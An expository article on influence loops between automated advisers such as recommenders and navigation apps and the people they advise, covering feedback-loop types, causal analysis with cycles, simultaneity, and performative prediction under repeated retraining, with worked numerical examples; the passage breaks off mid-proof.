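# Influence loops between automated advisers and the people they advise

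## How a system's advice comes back to it as data

In an influence loop, an automated system's output changes what a person does, and what the person does changes the system's later inputs. The most familiar examples are recommender systems, which pick videos, products or posts for each user. Navigation services also form such loops with drivers, as do chat assistants with the people who ask them for help. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle on online platforms. Users' choices supply the data that train the recommender, the recommender influences their next choices, and those choices go into the next round of training.

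Pedreschi and colleagues list traceability among the things that have changed since computers began giving advice. Platforms record both the suggestion and the choice that followed. A video platform records to the second when a viewer stopped watching, while a librarian who recommends a novel may never hear whether the reader finished it.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), which studies software agents in simple games, uses "influencer" for an agent whose output changes another's behaviour and "influencee" for the agent whose behaviour changes. In an advisory loop each side influences the other, so the labels follow the advice, with the adviser as the influencer and the person who receives the advice as the influencee. The return path is the route by which the influencee's changed behaviour gets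 back into the influencer's inputs.

### The four links

On a service that plays short videos one after another, for example, the system's output is the next video. A ranking model puts a clip about repairing chairs at the top of many candidates, and the person then watches it or swipes on.

The service records that choice but loses much of the information in it. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on user profiles for short-video recommendation, describes the rule one production system uses. A play of more than 7 seconds, or a play to the end, counts as an "effective view", and a video that appeared in the feed but was played for less than that counts as a negative. The system therefore records the same effective view for someone who watches a chair-repair clip for eight seconds in disbelief and someone who plans to mend a chair that evening.

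In the fourth link, the record becomes the system's next input. The method in *RECAP* takes up to 500 of a user's latest effective views, in chronological order, and uses them to revise a profile of the user in batches of up to fifty. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, a trade-press report on the ranking code published by the social network X, describes a model that works from each user's history of likes, replies and shares, after the company had removed "every single hand-engineered feature". Many of those likes were responses to posts the feed had recommended, so much of the model's input results from its own earlier output.

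Route advice has the same four links. The output is a suggested road, the choice is whether to take it, the record is the travel time along the road, and the next input is an updated estimate of traffic. With a chat assistant, the output is a reply. The person accepts it, argues, or asks for something else. The service stores the exchange and perhaps a rating, and the conversation so far is the input for the next reply.

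Some of the record doesn't come from the system's advice, because people also search for things or follow a friend's link. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a simulation study of repeated recommendation, choice and retraining, allows for this by letting its simulated users also choose on their own from items they already know about. The more often people choose on their own, the less of the record results from the system's own output.

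Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, reviewed the evidence for a loop between what users engage with, what the recommender shows them, and what they think. The step from engagement to recommendation is the most certain, because recommenders are designed to respond to engagement. On YouTube and TikTok, bots that "watched" one type of content tended to get more of it. For the steps from what users see to what they think, and from what they think to what they engage with, the review found effects that were often small and varied with the context. The researchers knew of no study that had measured all the steps consistently in real users of a recommender.

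By definition, an influence loop requires only a change in behaviour, though they also hold that it is of interest only if it changes what people think. A viewer who watches the chair video merely because it came up next has already altered the record, even if his opinion of chairs hasn't changed.

### Two speeds

The record can re-enter the system at two places. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) sort loops by the component that a decision feeds back into. In a feature feedback loop, the person's behaviour changes the features, which are the observations the model uses to make its next prediction. In a model feedback loop, the behaviour joins the training data and changes the model.

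A recommender's advice can change its input features within a single session. When a viewer finishes a clip about restoring a chair, the next request includes that fact, and the ranking model puts another restoration clip at the top. Only the model's input has changed, not the model itself. Chat assistants work this way within a conversation. If a person agrees with a doubtful first answer, that agreement becomes part of the text the assistant uses to produce its second answer.

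The loop that passes through training involves many people. Their records change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into rankings. Other people's choices then affect the ranking given to a newcomer who has never seen a chair video. For chat assistants, Pedreschi and colleagues point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's judgements of its replies. The adjusted model then influences the feedback people give later.

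Retraining used to be the slow loop, but in some systems it no longer is. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, complained that general-purpose software kept training completely separate from serving (the live use of a model), so a model could not respond to customer feedback in real time. They built a system at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, to train online. *TAGR* (2026) describes a more recent system for live-stream advertising on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users. The model trains continually on streaming logs of requests and reactions, and the platform copies the new parameters to its live servers at intervals. In such a system the two loops may have similar timescales, but they still differ in reach, since new parameters affect everyone the model serves.

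Slow feedback loops existed long before recommender systems. In *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society*, Trilling (2024) contrasts a newspaper whose editorial line and quarterly circulation figures affect each other with the rapid exchange between a TikTok user and the platform's algorithms.

### Influence without a loop, and change without influence

In one-way influence, the influencer affects the influencee but is not affected in return. Stray and colleagues mention the fixed "curricula" that extremist organisations use for recruitment, which influence students but do not change in response to them. A video service that played one unchanging list to everybody would be another case, however strongly the list affected its viewers. Jaques and colleagues deliberately arranged one-way influence in their first experiment.

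A system's inputs also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the system, as when snow slows traffic or a football final changes what people want to watch. Trilling calls such forces exogenous, meaning that the loop's output does not affect them. When a system's own behaviour changes its input data, machine learning researchers call the change auto-induced distributional shift.

Retraining on fresh data does not prove there is a loop either. Pagan and colleagues say there is no model feedback loop if an example would have entered the training set whatever the system had decided. The test is whether different advice would have led to different data. Snow would have slowed traffic on the road whatever the system advised. The football final is harder to judge, because a recommender that picks up the new interest will also recommend football to people who had only a little interest in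 it, and the log combines the final's effect and the recommender's in one rising number.

### Predictions that make themselves true or false

When a prediction determines what people see, it can produce data that confirm it. Suppose the chair video is quite ordinary, but the ranking model gives it a high chance of success. The service promotes it, and viewers click on it because it is in front of them and because people tend to trust the top of a list. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) lists this trust among the sources of distorted data. The log fills with clicks, and the prediction looks sound. In a higher-stakes example from Pagan and colleagues, a lender who expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

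Route advice can become wrong because drivers follow it. When a navigation service reports that a side road is clear, the road stays clear only if few drivers take it. Similarly, a route recommended as "eco-friendly" stops being so when too many drivers choose it. Pedreschi and colleagues recount that in 2017 Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent so many drivers off congested highways and into Leonia, a small New Jersey town with narrow, hilly streets, that people could not get out of their driveways. Pedreschi and colleagues also cite a traffic simulation in which navigation services could lengthen journeys and raise emissions once adoption had passed a threshold.

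So the forecast for the side road may have been right when the service made it but wrong by the time the drivers arrived, while the forecast for the chair video may have started out wrong and become right. Social scientists already had proofs about public forecasts of this kind in the 1950s, before any of these services existed.

Over many turns, a prediction that confirms itself tends to produce a reinforcing loop, which amplifies a change, and a prediction that defeats itself tends to produce a balancing loop, which damps it. Trilling's examples of balancing loops are the thermostat and the user who gets bored with recommendations that have become too similar and goes elsewhere. Pagan and colleagues warn that a reinforcing loop can level off when some quantity reaches its limit, and that a balancing loop does not guarantee stability.

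### The loop as two coupled systems

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, write both sides of the loop in the same mathematical form. Each side is a dynamical system, a rule for how certain quantities change from one time step to the next. The internal state *x* is what a side carries over from step to step: for a viewer, tastes or attention; for a recommender, its estimates of what the viewer likes. The state update *f* gives the next state from the present state, the input *u* and a disturbance *w*:

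x(t+1) = f( x(t), u(t), w(t) )

A second function, *g*, gives the output *y*, the part that the other side receives:

y(t) = g( x(t), u(t), w(t) )

The two systems are coupled by making each one's output the other's input. The recommender's output at step *t* is the viewer's input at step *t*. The outputs of all the viewers at step *t* form the recommender's input at step *t*+1, so one viewer's clicks can affect what another viewer is shown. Outside events such as the football final belong in *w*. Dean and colleagues also require that the recommender's output change the user's internal state. They grant that a recommender that only refines its estimates of fixed tastes also forms a feedback loop, but they leave such models aside.

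The worked example concerns boredom. The viewer's state is an attention span, which fades over time and which good videos restore. The next attention span is half the present one plus the quality of the video, and watch time is quality times attention span. If quality stays at 1, an attention span of 2 stays at 2 (half of 2, plus 1), and so does watch time.

The example does not specify how the recommender responds to the viewer, so we have to add a rule to close the loop. Suppose the quality accidentally drops to 0.9 for one video. In one version, watch time does not affect quality, which returns to 1 with the next video. In the other, the service saves its better videos for people who watch a lot, and sets the next video's quality at half the last watch time. Without the drop, this rule would also have kept the viewer's watch time at 2 indefinitely.

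| Step | Quality, no return path | Attention span | Watch time | Quality, with return path | Attention span | Watch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 0.86 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.79 | 1.78 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 0.70 | 1.68 | 1.18 |

At step 2 the attention span is 1.90 in both versions (half of 2, plus 0.9). The viewer then recovers in the version without a return path, but in the other, the shorter watch time leads to a worse video, which restores less attention. By the fifth step, one slightly poor video has reduced watch time by about two fifths from its starting level. An analyst who had only the log would see a viewer losing interest, and would think each cut in quality was justified by the drop in watch time before it.

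Suppose a gentler rule sets the next quality at 0.75 plus an eighth of the last watch time. The resting point is unchanged, but the same slip now fades. Recovery is slower than it would be with no return path, with watch time back to 1.94 at the fifth step instead of 1.99. Both rules close the loop, but the slip grows only if the response is strong enough. The harsher rule is also unrealistic in the upward direction, because one slightly better video would raise quality and attention without limit. Real loops saturate, as Stray and colleagues point out, if only because people have limited time.

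Nobody has such equations for a real viewer, which makes it hard to identify causes, predict where a loop will settle (or whether it will), and test the system. Causes are hard to identify because each side's behaviour both affects and is affected by the other's. Testing is awkward because the people whose behaviour is used to judge the system have been taking its advice.

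## Why circular influence defeats ordinary causal analysis

A log may show recommendations and clicks rising and falling together. To say how much of the clicking the recommendations cause, an analyst first needs to specify which variables affect which, usually with a causal graph. The graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For example, if a viewer's clicks depend on taste and on what the feed shows, one arrow runs from taste to clicks and another from recommendations to clicks. The graph is based on a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable's value in terms of its direct causes and some outside disturbance.

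An intervention replaces one of the equations. To find out what would happen if the service showed everybody ten chair videos, written do(recommendations = 10), the analyst replaces the equation that normally sets the recommendations with the value ten and solves the others. Intervening differs from looking up the people who happened to get ten chair videos, because those people got them for a reason, perhaps because they like chairs.

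Most of the standard tools assume that no path of arrows in the causal graph leads from a variable back to itself. The analyst can therefore calculate the variables in order, causes before effects, and each has exactly one value for given disturbances. Intervening on a variable deletes its equation, which can't create a cycle, so every intervention also has exactly one answer. The analyst can also use a rule called d-separation to find from the graph which variables must be statistically independent once the values of certain others are known. An influence loop removes this order of calculation because, for example, clicks and recommendations depend on each other.

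### Two agents choosing at once

Suppose a feed and a viewer each pick comedy or drama at the same moment. The feed copies the viewer, and the viewer picks the opposite of what the feed shows. If the feed shows comedy, the viewer picks drama, but then the feed should have shown drama. None of the four combinations satisfies both rules. If the viewer copies the feed instead, two combinations satisfy both rules, comedy with comedy and drama with drama, and the rules don't determine which one occurs.

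*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) gives the same pair of cases with numbers. If each of two variables must equal the other, any shared value is a solution, and so is any probability distribution over those values. If the first must equal the second and the second must equal the first plus one, no solution exists.

A real feed and viewer take turns. If one copied and the other opposed, they would alternate between comedy and drama forever. If both copied, they would stay with whichever came up first. So equations with no solution correspond to a process that never settles, and equations with several solutions correspond to a process whose final state depends on its history, which the equations leave out. Making one agent act first, as Jaques and colleagues did in their games, also removes the circle.

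### A loop with numbers

Many loops do have exactly one solution, and they can still mislead. Measure clicks and recommendations as departures from their usual levels, and suppose that

clicks = 0.5 × recommendations + u

recommendations = 0.8 × clicks + v

*u* covers everything else that affects clicks, such as a free evening, and *v* covers everything else that affects recommendations, such as a new batch of videos. The two disturbances are independent and have equal variance.

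Now let *v* rise by one unit. Recommendations rise by 1 and clicks by 0.5. The extra clicks bring 0.4 more recommendations, which bring 0.2 more clicks, and the next turn brings 0.08 more. Each turn returns 0.4 of the one before, because 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. This product is the loop gain. Substituting one equation into the other gives the whole sum at once:

clicks = (u + 0.5v) / (1 − 0.4)

recommendations = (0.8u + v) / (1 − 0.4)

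The total effect of the push on clicks is therefore 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83, against a direct effect of 0.5.

An analyst with only the log might use regression to fit the straight line that best predicts clicks from recommendations. Its slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of recommendations. The factors of 0.6 cancel, leaving (0.8 + 0.5) / (0.64 + 1), or 0.79. This slope is too high because a viewer with a free evening clicks more, the feed responds with more recommendations, and the slope then includes those earlier clicks as if the recommendations had caused them.

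All three numbers are correct answers to something. If the service overrides its own rule and fixes the number of recommendations, each extra one adds 0.5 clicks. If it nudges the recommender and leaves the loop running, the nudge adds 0.83. The 0.79 is right for guessing a viewer's clicks from the recommendations in the log, as long as nobody changes anything. That it lies so close to 0.83 is an accident, which disappears when the recommender responds more strongly to clicks:

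| Recommender's response to a click | Loop gain | Total effect of a unit push in v on clicks | Regression slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.70 |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.50 | 0.59 |
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 5.00 | 0.54 |
| 1.98 | 0.99 | 50.00 | 0.50 |

As the gain approaches 1, the total effect grows without limit, while the regression slope returns to the direct effect. At a gain of 1, the recommender's response is 2, so "recommendations are twice clicks" and "clicks are half of recommendations" describe the same line. Near that gain, the data spread out along this line, so the regression slope is close to the line's slope. An analyst could then estimate the direct effect almost exactly and still underestimate the effect of a small change to the recommender by a factor of a hundred.

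At a gain of exactly 1, the equations have no solution unless the disturbances happen to cancel. Above 1 they can be solved again, but the solution doesn't describe how the loop behaves. With a gain of 2, the solution implies that a one-unit increase in *v* lowers clicks by 0.5, when in fact each turn of the loop adds twice as much as the last and clicks grow without limit.

For the bored viewer, a small, lasting rise in quality eventually raises watch time by four times as much. Half of that increase comes directly and half through a longer attention span. The gain was therefore 2 under the harsh rule (half of four), so the slip grew, and 0.5 under the gentle rule (an eighth of four), so it faded.

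The *Supplement to “Foundations of Structural Causal Models”* gives the general condition for linear loops with any number of variables. If *B* is the matrix of direct effects and *I* is the identity matrix, the equations have exactly one solution when *I* − *B* is invertible. If the spectral radius of *B* (the size of its largest eigenvalue) is below one, the inverse equals *I* + *B* + *B*² + …. This series adds up the effects along paths of every length, as the sum 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.08 + … does for two variables.

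### Simultaneity and the reflection problem

Economists call this difficulty simultaneity. It is best known from markets, where price affects the quantities people demand and supply, and those quantities affect price. Suppose buyers want one unit less for each unit rise in price, sellers offer one unit more, and the shocks to demand and supply are equally large. The price adjusts until demand equals supply. A regression of quantity on price then gives a slope of zero, the average of the buyers' −1 and the sellers' +1, and an unwary analyst would conclude that buyers don't respond to price.

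The classic remedy is an instrumental variable, something that changes one side of the loop without directly affecting the other. A bad harvest, for example, changes the supply of food but not the demand for it. In the recommendation loop, a server fault that adds one unit to *v* raises recommendations by 1.67 and clicks by 0.83. Dividing the rise in clicks by the rise in recommendations gives the direct effect of recommendations on clicks, 0.5. But it is hard to know that the fault affected clicks only through recommendations. If it also made the videos load slowly, the division gives a wrong answer.

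Without such outside help, an analyst may not even be able to tell from the log that a loop exists. If the disturbances follow a bell curve, two variances and one covariance summarise everything in the data, but the model has four unknowns (the two direct effects and the variances of the two disturbances). A one-way model, in which recommendations vary by themselves and clicks equal 0.79 times recommendations plus noise, can reproduce the same data exactly. Only outside knowledge, such as knowing that the two disturbances have equal variance, would rule out the one-way model.

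Loops among people in a group raise a related problem, which Manski (1991; journal version 1993) named the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. Someone who knows nothing about mirrors and sees a person and their reflection move together can't tell which one leads. Manski defines an endogenous social effect as one in which a person's tendency to behave in some way varies with how common that behaviour is in their reference group. People in a group may also behave alike because they have similar tastes or live in similar conditions, and researchers have to tell these explanations apart.

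Two different kinds of influence can produce the same data. Suppose each person watches one hour of video for every free hour they have, plus half the average viewing time of a large group. Mean viewing then equals mean free time plus half of mean viewing, so mean viewing is twice mean free time. Substituting this back, each person's viewing equals their own free time plus the group's mean free time. Now suppose instead that people ignore what others watch, but each hour of the group's mean free time makes them watch an extra hour. The equation and the data are the same. Yet if a campaign persuaded some members to watch less, the others would also watch less in the first case but not in the second.

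Manski also shows that the choice of groups can make the effect impossible to recover. Call the attributes that define the groups *x* and the attributes that directly affect behaviour *z*. If *x* and *z* are statistically independent, every group has the same mix of people and the same average behaviour, so there is nothing to learn from comparing groups. If *x* determines *z*, everyone in a group has the same *z*, and we can't separate the effect of the group's average behaviour from the effect of *z* itself. The useful cases are those where *x* and *z* are related but *x* doesn't fully determine *z*. Later econometric work is more encouraging for linear models, particularly where people have different but overlapping circles of friends, because a friend's friend can then serve the same purpose as the harvest.

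Recommenders often create something like Manski's groups by design. Many find users with similar histories and show each user what the others chose. When these users keep making similar choices, the cause may be the similarity used to group them or the recommendations they received.

### What survives in a graph with cycles

Bongers and colleagues list six convenient properties of acyclic models and show that none of them holds for cyclic models in general. An acyclic model implies a single probability distribution over its variables. It remains valid after any intervention, and also after the analyst drops unobservable variables. The remaining graph still fits the reduced model. The variables obey the independences that d-separation predicts, and the arrows can be read directly as causes.

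Intervening on a model that contains a loop can leave the model with no solution. In one example from the paper, two variables form a loop with a gain of exactly 1, and a third variable offsets it, so the model has solutions. Fixing the third variable at 1 removes that offset, and no solution remains. If the loop is between clicks and recommendations and the third variable is boredom, the question "what would happen if viewers never got bored?" has no answer within the model.

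The failure of d-separation is subtler. In another example, two independent outside variables each set the strength of one arrow in a loop, such as how strongly a feed responds to clicks and how readily a viewer clicks. The two become dependent once an analyst knows the values of both variables inside the loop, although d-separation implies they should stay independent. This happens because the loop gain is the product of the two strengths, and the values inside the loop carry information about that product. Bongers and colleagues therefore use a stricter rule called σ-separation. In effect, it replaces all the equations in a loop with their joint solution, which removes the cycle, and then applies d-separation to the result. σ-separation supports fewer conclusions about independence, but d-separation still holds in some special cases, including many linear models.

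All six properties hold again for a class of models that the paper calls simple, with σ-separation as the general rule for independence. A model is simple if any subset of its equations has exactly one solution for that subset's variables, given the values of the rest. The linear loop of clicks and recommendations is simple whenever its gain differs from 1. The model of a feed and a viewer that copy each other is not simple, because its two equations together have many solutions.

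Simplicity guarantees that a causal question has an answer, but not that anyone can find it in a log. The loop with gain 0.4 is simple, so every intervention on it has a definite result, yet the regression still gives 0.79.

### Unrolling the loop in time

The obvious reply is that nothing causes itself. Bongers and colleagues note that the underlying processes have no cycles over time, and that cycles appear when one approximates such a process or describes its equilibrium. So an analyst can draw a separate point for each variable at each moment. Monday's clicks affect Tuesday's recommendations, which affect Tuesday's clicks, and every arrow points forward in time. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019) describe the standard way to draw this in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, a theoretical paper on planning among several agents. A two-stage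 network shows how the variables at one step depend on those at the step before, and repeating it for each step extends the graph over time.

This works if the records are good enough. Suppose each recommendation responds to the click before it, and *u* and *v* take new, independent values at every step. Regressing each step's clicks on that step's recommendations now gives 0.5, because a disturbance to clicks can't have affected recommendations that came earlier.

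But the measurements must be at least as frequent as the influence. A viewer may swipe through a hundred clips in an evening while the feed adjusts after each one. If the analyst has only daily totals, the viewer and the feed have responded to each other many times within a single row of data. Over a long day, the totals nearly satisfy the original pair of equations, and the slope returns to 0.79. Platforms usually have finer-grained records, but outside researchers may not.

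Even a perfect log does not record the person's hidden state. Suppose *u* is taste, which differs between viewers and stays constant over time, while *v* still takes a fresh value at every step. Someone who loves chair videos clicked on them yesterday, gets more of them today and clicks again. Taste has affected both the recommendation and the click, which makes it a confounder, a common cause that creates a misleading association. Here the regression across viewers gives 0.95, a worse estimate than the one from the original loop.

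Comparing each viewer only with himself at other times would control for fixed tastes, but not for a state that the recommender itself changes, such as the bored viewer's attention span.

A longer history helps somewhat. Oliehoek and colleagues explain that when part of the state is hidden, an agent's latest observation contains less information than its full history of actions and observations. In their running example, robots search a house for an object such as a lost remote control, and a robot that remembers only its latest sensor reading doesn't know which rooms it has already searched. A probability distribution over the possible hidden states, updated after each observation, can summarise the whole history without loss. But calculating it requires a model of how the state changes and how it produces observations, which the paper assumes is given. An analyst studying a viewer's attention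 or beliefs is still trying to learn that model.

### Advice that never varies

In the linear loop, *v* changed recommendations for reasons unrelated to the viewer. Without *v*, recommendations would be exactly 0.8 times clicks, and a regression of clicks on recommendations would give a slope of 1.25. That is 1 divided by 0.8, the inverse of the recommender's rule, and it contains no information about how viewers respond.

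Missing variation of this kind is a separate obstacle, which remains even when the graph has no cycle. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study a single turn of the loop. A person has features *X*, a model turns them into a prediction *Ŷ* = *f*(*X*), and the outcome *Y* depends on both, as with the lender whose forecast of default makes default more likely. They want the expected outcome for a person with features *x* if the prediction were set to *ŷ*:

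M(x, ŷ) = E[ Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ) ]

Anyone who knew *M*, the function that maps a person's features and prediction to an outcome, could foresee the outcomes under a new model before deploying it. But if the deployed model *f* is a fixed rule, everybody with the same features gets the same prediction. The data then contain no outcomes for people with those features under a different prediction, and a function that ignores the prediction can fit the data as well as *M* does. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, data from one such deployment cannot determine *M*, however many people the data cover.

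The problem remains even if an analyst leaves the service's prediction out of the analysis. Suppose each unit of prediction adds α to the outcome, and the analyst learns to predict outcomes from features alone while the old model is in use. When the service switches to a new model, the analyst's average squared error grows by α² times the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. The error stays the same only if α is zero or the two models make the same predictions.

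Including the prediction as a model input can be worse than leaving it out, as the researchers found when they simulated outcomes for people in US Census data. With a fixed linear predictor and 200,000 records, their fitted model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction, including the part that came directly from the features. When they switched to a very different predictor, the fitted model made larger errors than a model fitted without the predictions.

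The simplest way to recover the effect is to randomise the advice, which is also a way to test deployed systems. If chance sometimes gives people with the same features different predictions, their outcomes can be compared. To evaluate a new model this way, the old deployment must have had some chance of giving each kind of person any prediction the new model would make. Noise with an unlimited range meets this condition for every new model, while noise within narrow bounds supports conclusions only about models similar to the old one. In the simulations even a little noise was enough, although with 5,000 records the errors grew as the new model's predictions moved further from the old one's. Randomising is harder outside a simulation. A lender would have to assign interest rates at random, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that regulation is an obstacle.

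A fixed rule can also be enough to separate the effect of the advice from the direct effect of the features, if the rule is more complicated than that direct effect. Suppose the outcome is *x* + 0.5*ŷ*, where *x* is a feature and *ŷ* is the prediction given as advice. If the predictor is *ŷ* = *x*, the outcome is 1.5*x*, and any split of the 1.5 between the feature and the advice fits the data. If the predictor is *ŷ* = *x*² + *x*, the outcome is 1.5*x* + 0.5*x*². An analyst who knows that the direct effect is linear can attribute the *x*² term to the advice and recover the 0.5. The general result requires that the two effects add rather than interact, and that the predictor is not a multiple of any function the direct effect could be.

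Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider this condition plausible, since modern predictors are usually very flexible and there is little reason for the effect of a prediction to resemble the effect of the features. But it fails for a predictor that exactly matches the average outcomes of its own deployment. With additive effects, such a predictor satisfies *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) + α*f*(*x*), where *g* is the direct effect of the features, so *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) / (1 − α), a multiple of the direct effect. The method therefore has more difficulty separating the two effects the more closely an operator fits the model to its own results.

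Researchers can also estimate a prediction's effect when predictions take only a few distinct values. If a service promotes a video only when its score passes a threshold, videos just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike except for the promotion, so a jump in viewing there shows the promotion's effect. Extending that estimate to videos far from the threshold again requires assuming that the effects of the features and the prediction add together.

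All three routes require a record of the predictions people received, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say benchmark datasets rarely include. They also recommend changing a deployed model gradually, because conclusions about a very different model depend more heavily on the assumptions.

Their results also assume that predictions don't change people's features and that one person's prediction doesn't affect another person's outcome. A recommender that uses viewing histories violates the first assumption after a single turn, because the history then includes choices made on its advice. The second assumption fails where users influence one another, and changing one viewer's recommendations may then affect that viewer differently than deploying the new model to everyone would.

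## What repeated retraining does when predictions change behaviour

Operators of deployed models can't always work out causes and effects before acting. When a model's predictions stop matching the data, they usually retrain it on recent records, deploy it, and repeat this whenever the match gets worse. If the predictions change what people do, each new model also changes the data. Economists argued over a version of this problem long before machine learning researchers studied it.

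### Can a published forecast come true?

In a 1928 thesis, Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy. He reasoned that a forecast published with authority causes economic activity that changes the outcome (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). Adjusting the forecast for this reaction doesn't obviously help, because people could react to the adjusted forecast and falsify that too, and so on without end. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *Reflexive Prediction*, describe how this regress had led people to think correct public forecasts might be impossible.

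Suppose a video service forecasts the probability that a viewer will watch a particular video, and promotes the video more heavily when the forecast is higher. If the forecast is *q*, the viewer watches with probability 0.3 + 0.5*q*. A forecast of 0.2 therefore leads to a probability of 0.4. When the service corrects its forecast to 0.4, the probability rises to 0.5, and when it corrects the forecast to 0.5, the probability rises to 0.55. Every forecast in this sequence is wrong, so the corrections never end, but each error is half the previous one. The forecasts approach 0.6, which would be accurate because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

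In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani proved that, under quite general conditions, there is a price forecast that stays correct after people react to it. Herbert Simon made the same argument that year about election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the expected winner or the underdog. Both proofs need the outcome to stay within fixed limits and respond continuously to the forecast.

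For a single probability, the proof can be drawn in a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. The response curve shows the probability that results from each forecast, and a forecast comes true where the curve meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. At a forecast of 0 the curve can't be below the diagonal, because no probability is below 0, and at a forecast of 1 it can't be above the diagonal. If the curve has no breaks, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. In the video example, the curve starts at 0.3, ends at 0.8 and crosses the diagonal at 0.6. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem instead.

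A forecaster can know that a correct forecast exists without knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know people's whole response to the forecast, including how far they will believe it. He also describes a 1964 extension by Rothschild, who used a standard model of farm prices. The price settled after some shrinking swings when public forecasts were perfect, but never reached equilibrium when they were imperfect. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

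The effect of publishing a forecast also depends on how people respond to it. Palacio-Vera's own model contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. People revise their expectations after each error. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct unpublished one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. If everybody is a tracker, a forecast that everybody believes can come true even when no correct unpublished forecast was possible, and the forecaster's main problem is getting people to believe the forecast.

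### From one forecast to a model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the question into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. An economic forecast is one number for everybody, while a model predicts each person's outcome from that person's features. Predictions can change these features as well as the outcomes, for example when a borrower closes a credit line to get a better score.

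Their central device is the distribution map, *D*. It takes a model's parameters, θ, and gives the distribution *D*(θ) of the data that the operator will observe after deploying that model. In the video example, the only parameter is the forecast *q*, and *D*(*q*) is the distribution of a yes-or-no outcome with a 0.3 + 0.5*q* chance of yes. The map never changes, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution of data.

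A loss function ℓ(*z*; θ) measures how badly the model does on a record *z*. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself produces:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

Repeated risk minimisation is an idealised form of retraining. At each step the operator finds the model that best fits the data produced by the last one:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ(t))

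Suppose the service uses squared loss, (*y* − *q*)², where *y* is 1 if the viewer watches and 0 otherwise. The best fit is then the observed frequency of watching, so retraining produces the sequence above: 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.55 and so on towards 0.6.

A stable point is a model that best fits the data its own deployment produces, so retraining returns the same model. In the example, the stable point is a forecast of 0.6. A performative optimum is a model with the lowest performative risk. In the example, it is a forecast of 1, although the viewer then watches only 80% of the time.

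Operators can recognise a stable point much more easily than an optimum. They collect data under the current model, fit a new one and check whether it does better. To confirm an optimum, they would need to know how every other model would perform on the data its own use would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data an operator sees there never contradict the model.

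### Why retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if people respond weakly enough to the predictions. How weak the response must be depends on the shape of the loss function.

The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data can change when the model changes. The paper measures the difference between two distributions by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the records must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the difference in probability. Changing the forecast by 0.1 changes the probability by 0.05, so ε is 0.5.

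Strong convexity, γ, is the least upward curvature of the loss as the parameters change. A strongly convex loss is shaped like a bowl without a flat bottom, so it has only one best fit, and tilting the bowl slightly moves that fit only slightly. Smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. For squared loss, γ and β are both 2.

The theorem requires ε < γ/β, which is 0.5 < 1 in the example. After *k* rounds, the distance to the stable point is at most (εβ/γ)^k times the starting distance. The video forecasts match this bound exactly, with distances of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The factor εβ/γ limits how much of a change in the model can come back after one round of retraining, so it serves as the loop gain here.

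The proof compares *G*(θ), the model produced by one round of retraining from θ, with *G*(θ′), the model produced by one round from θ′. It uses the slope of the loss at *G*(θ′).

1. On the data from θ′, the slope is zero, because *G*(θ′) is the best fit to those data.
2. On the data from θ, the best fit is *G*(θ). Strong convexity makes the slope at *G*(θ′) at least γ times the distance between *G*(θ) and *G*(θ′).
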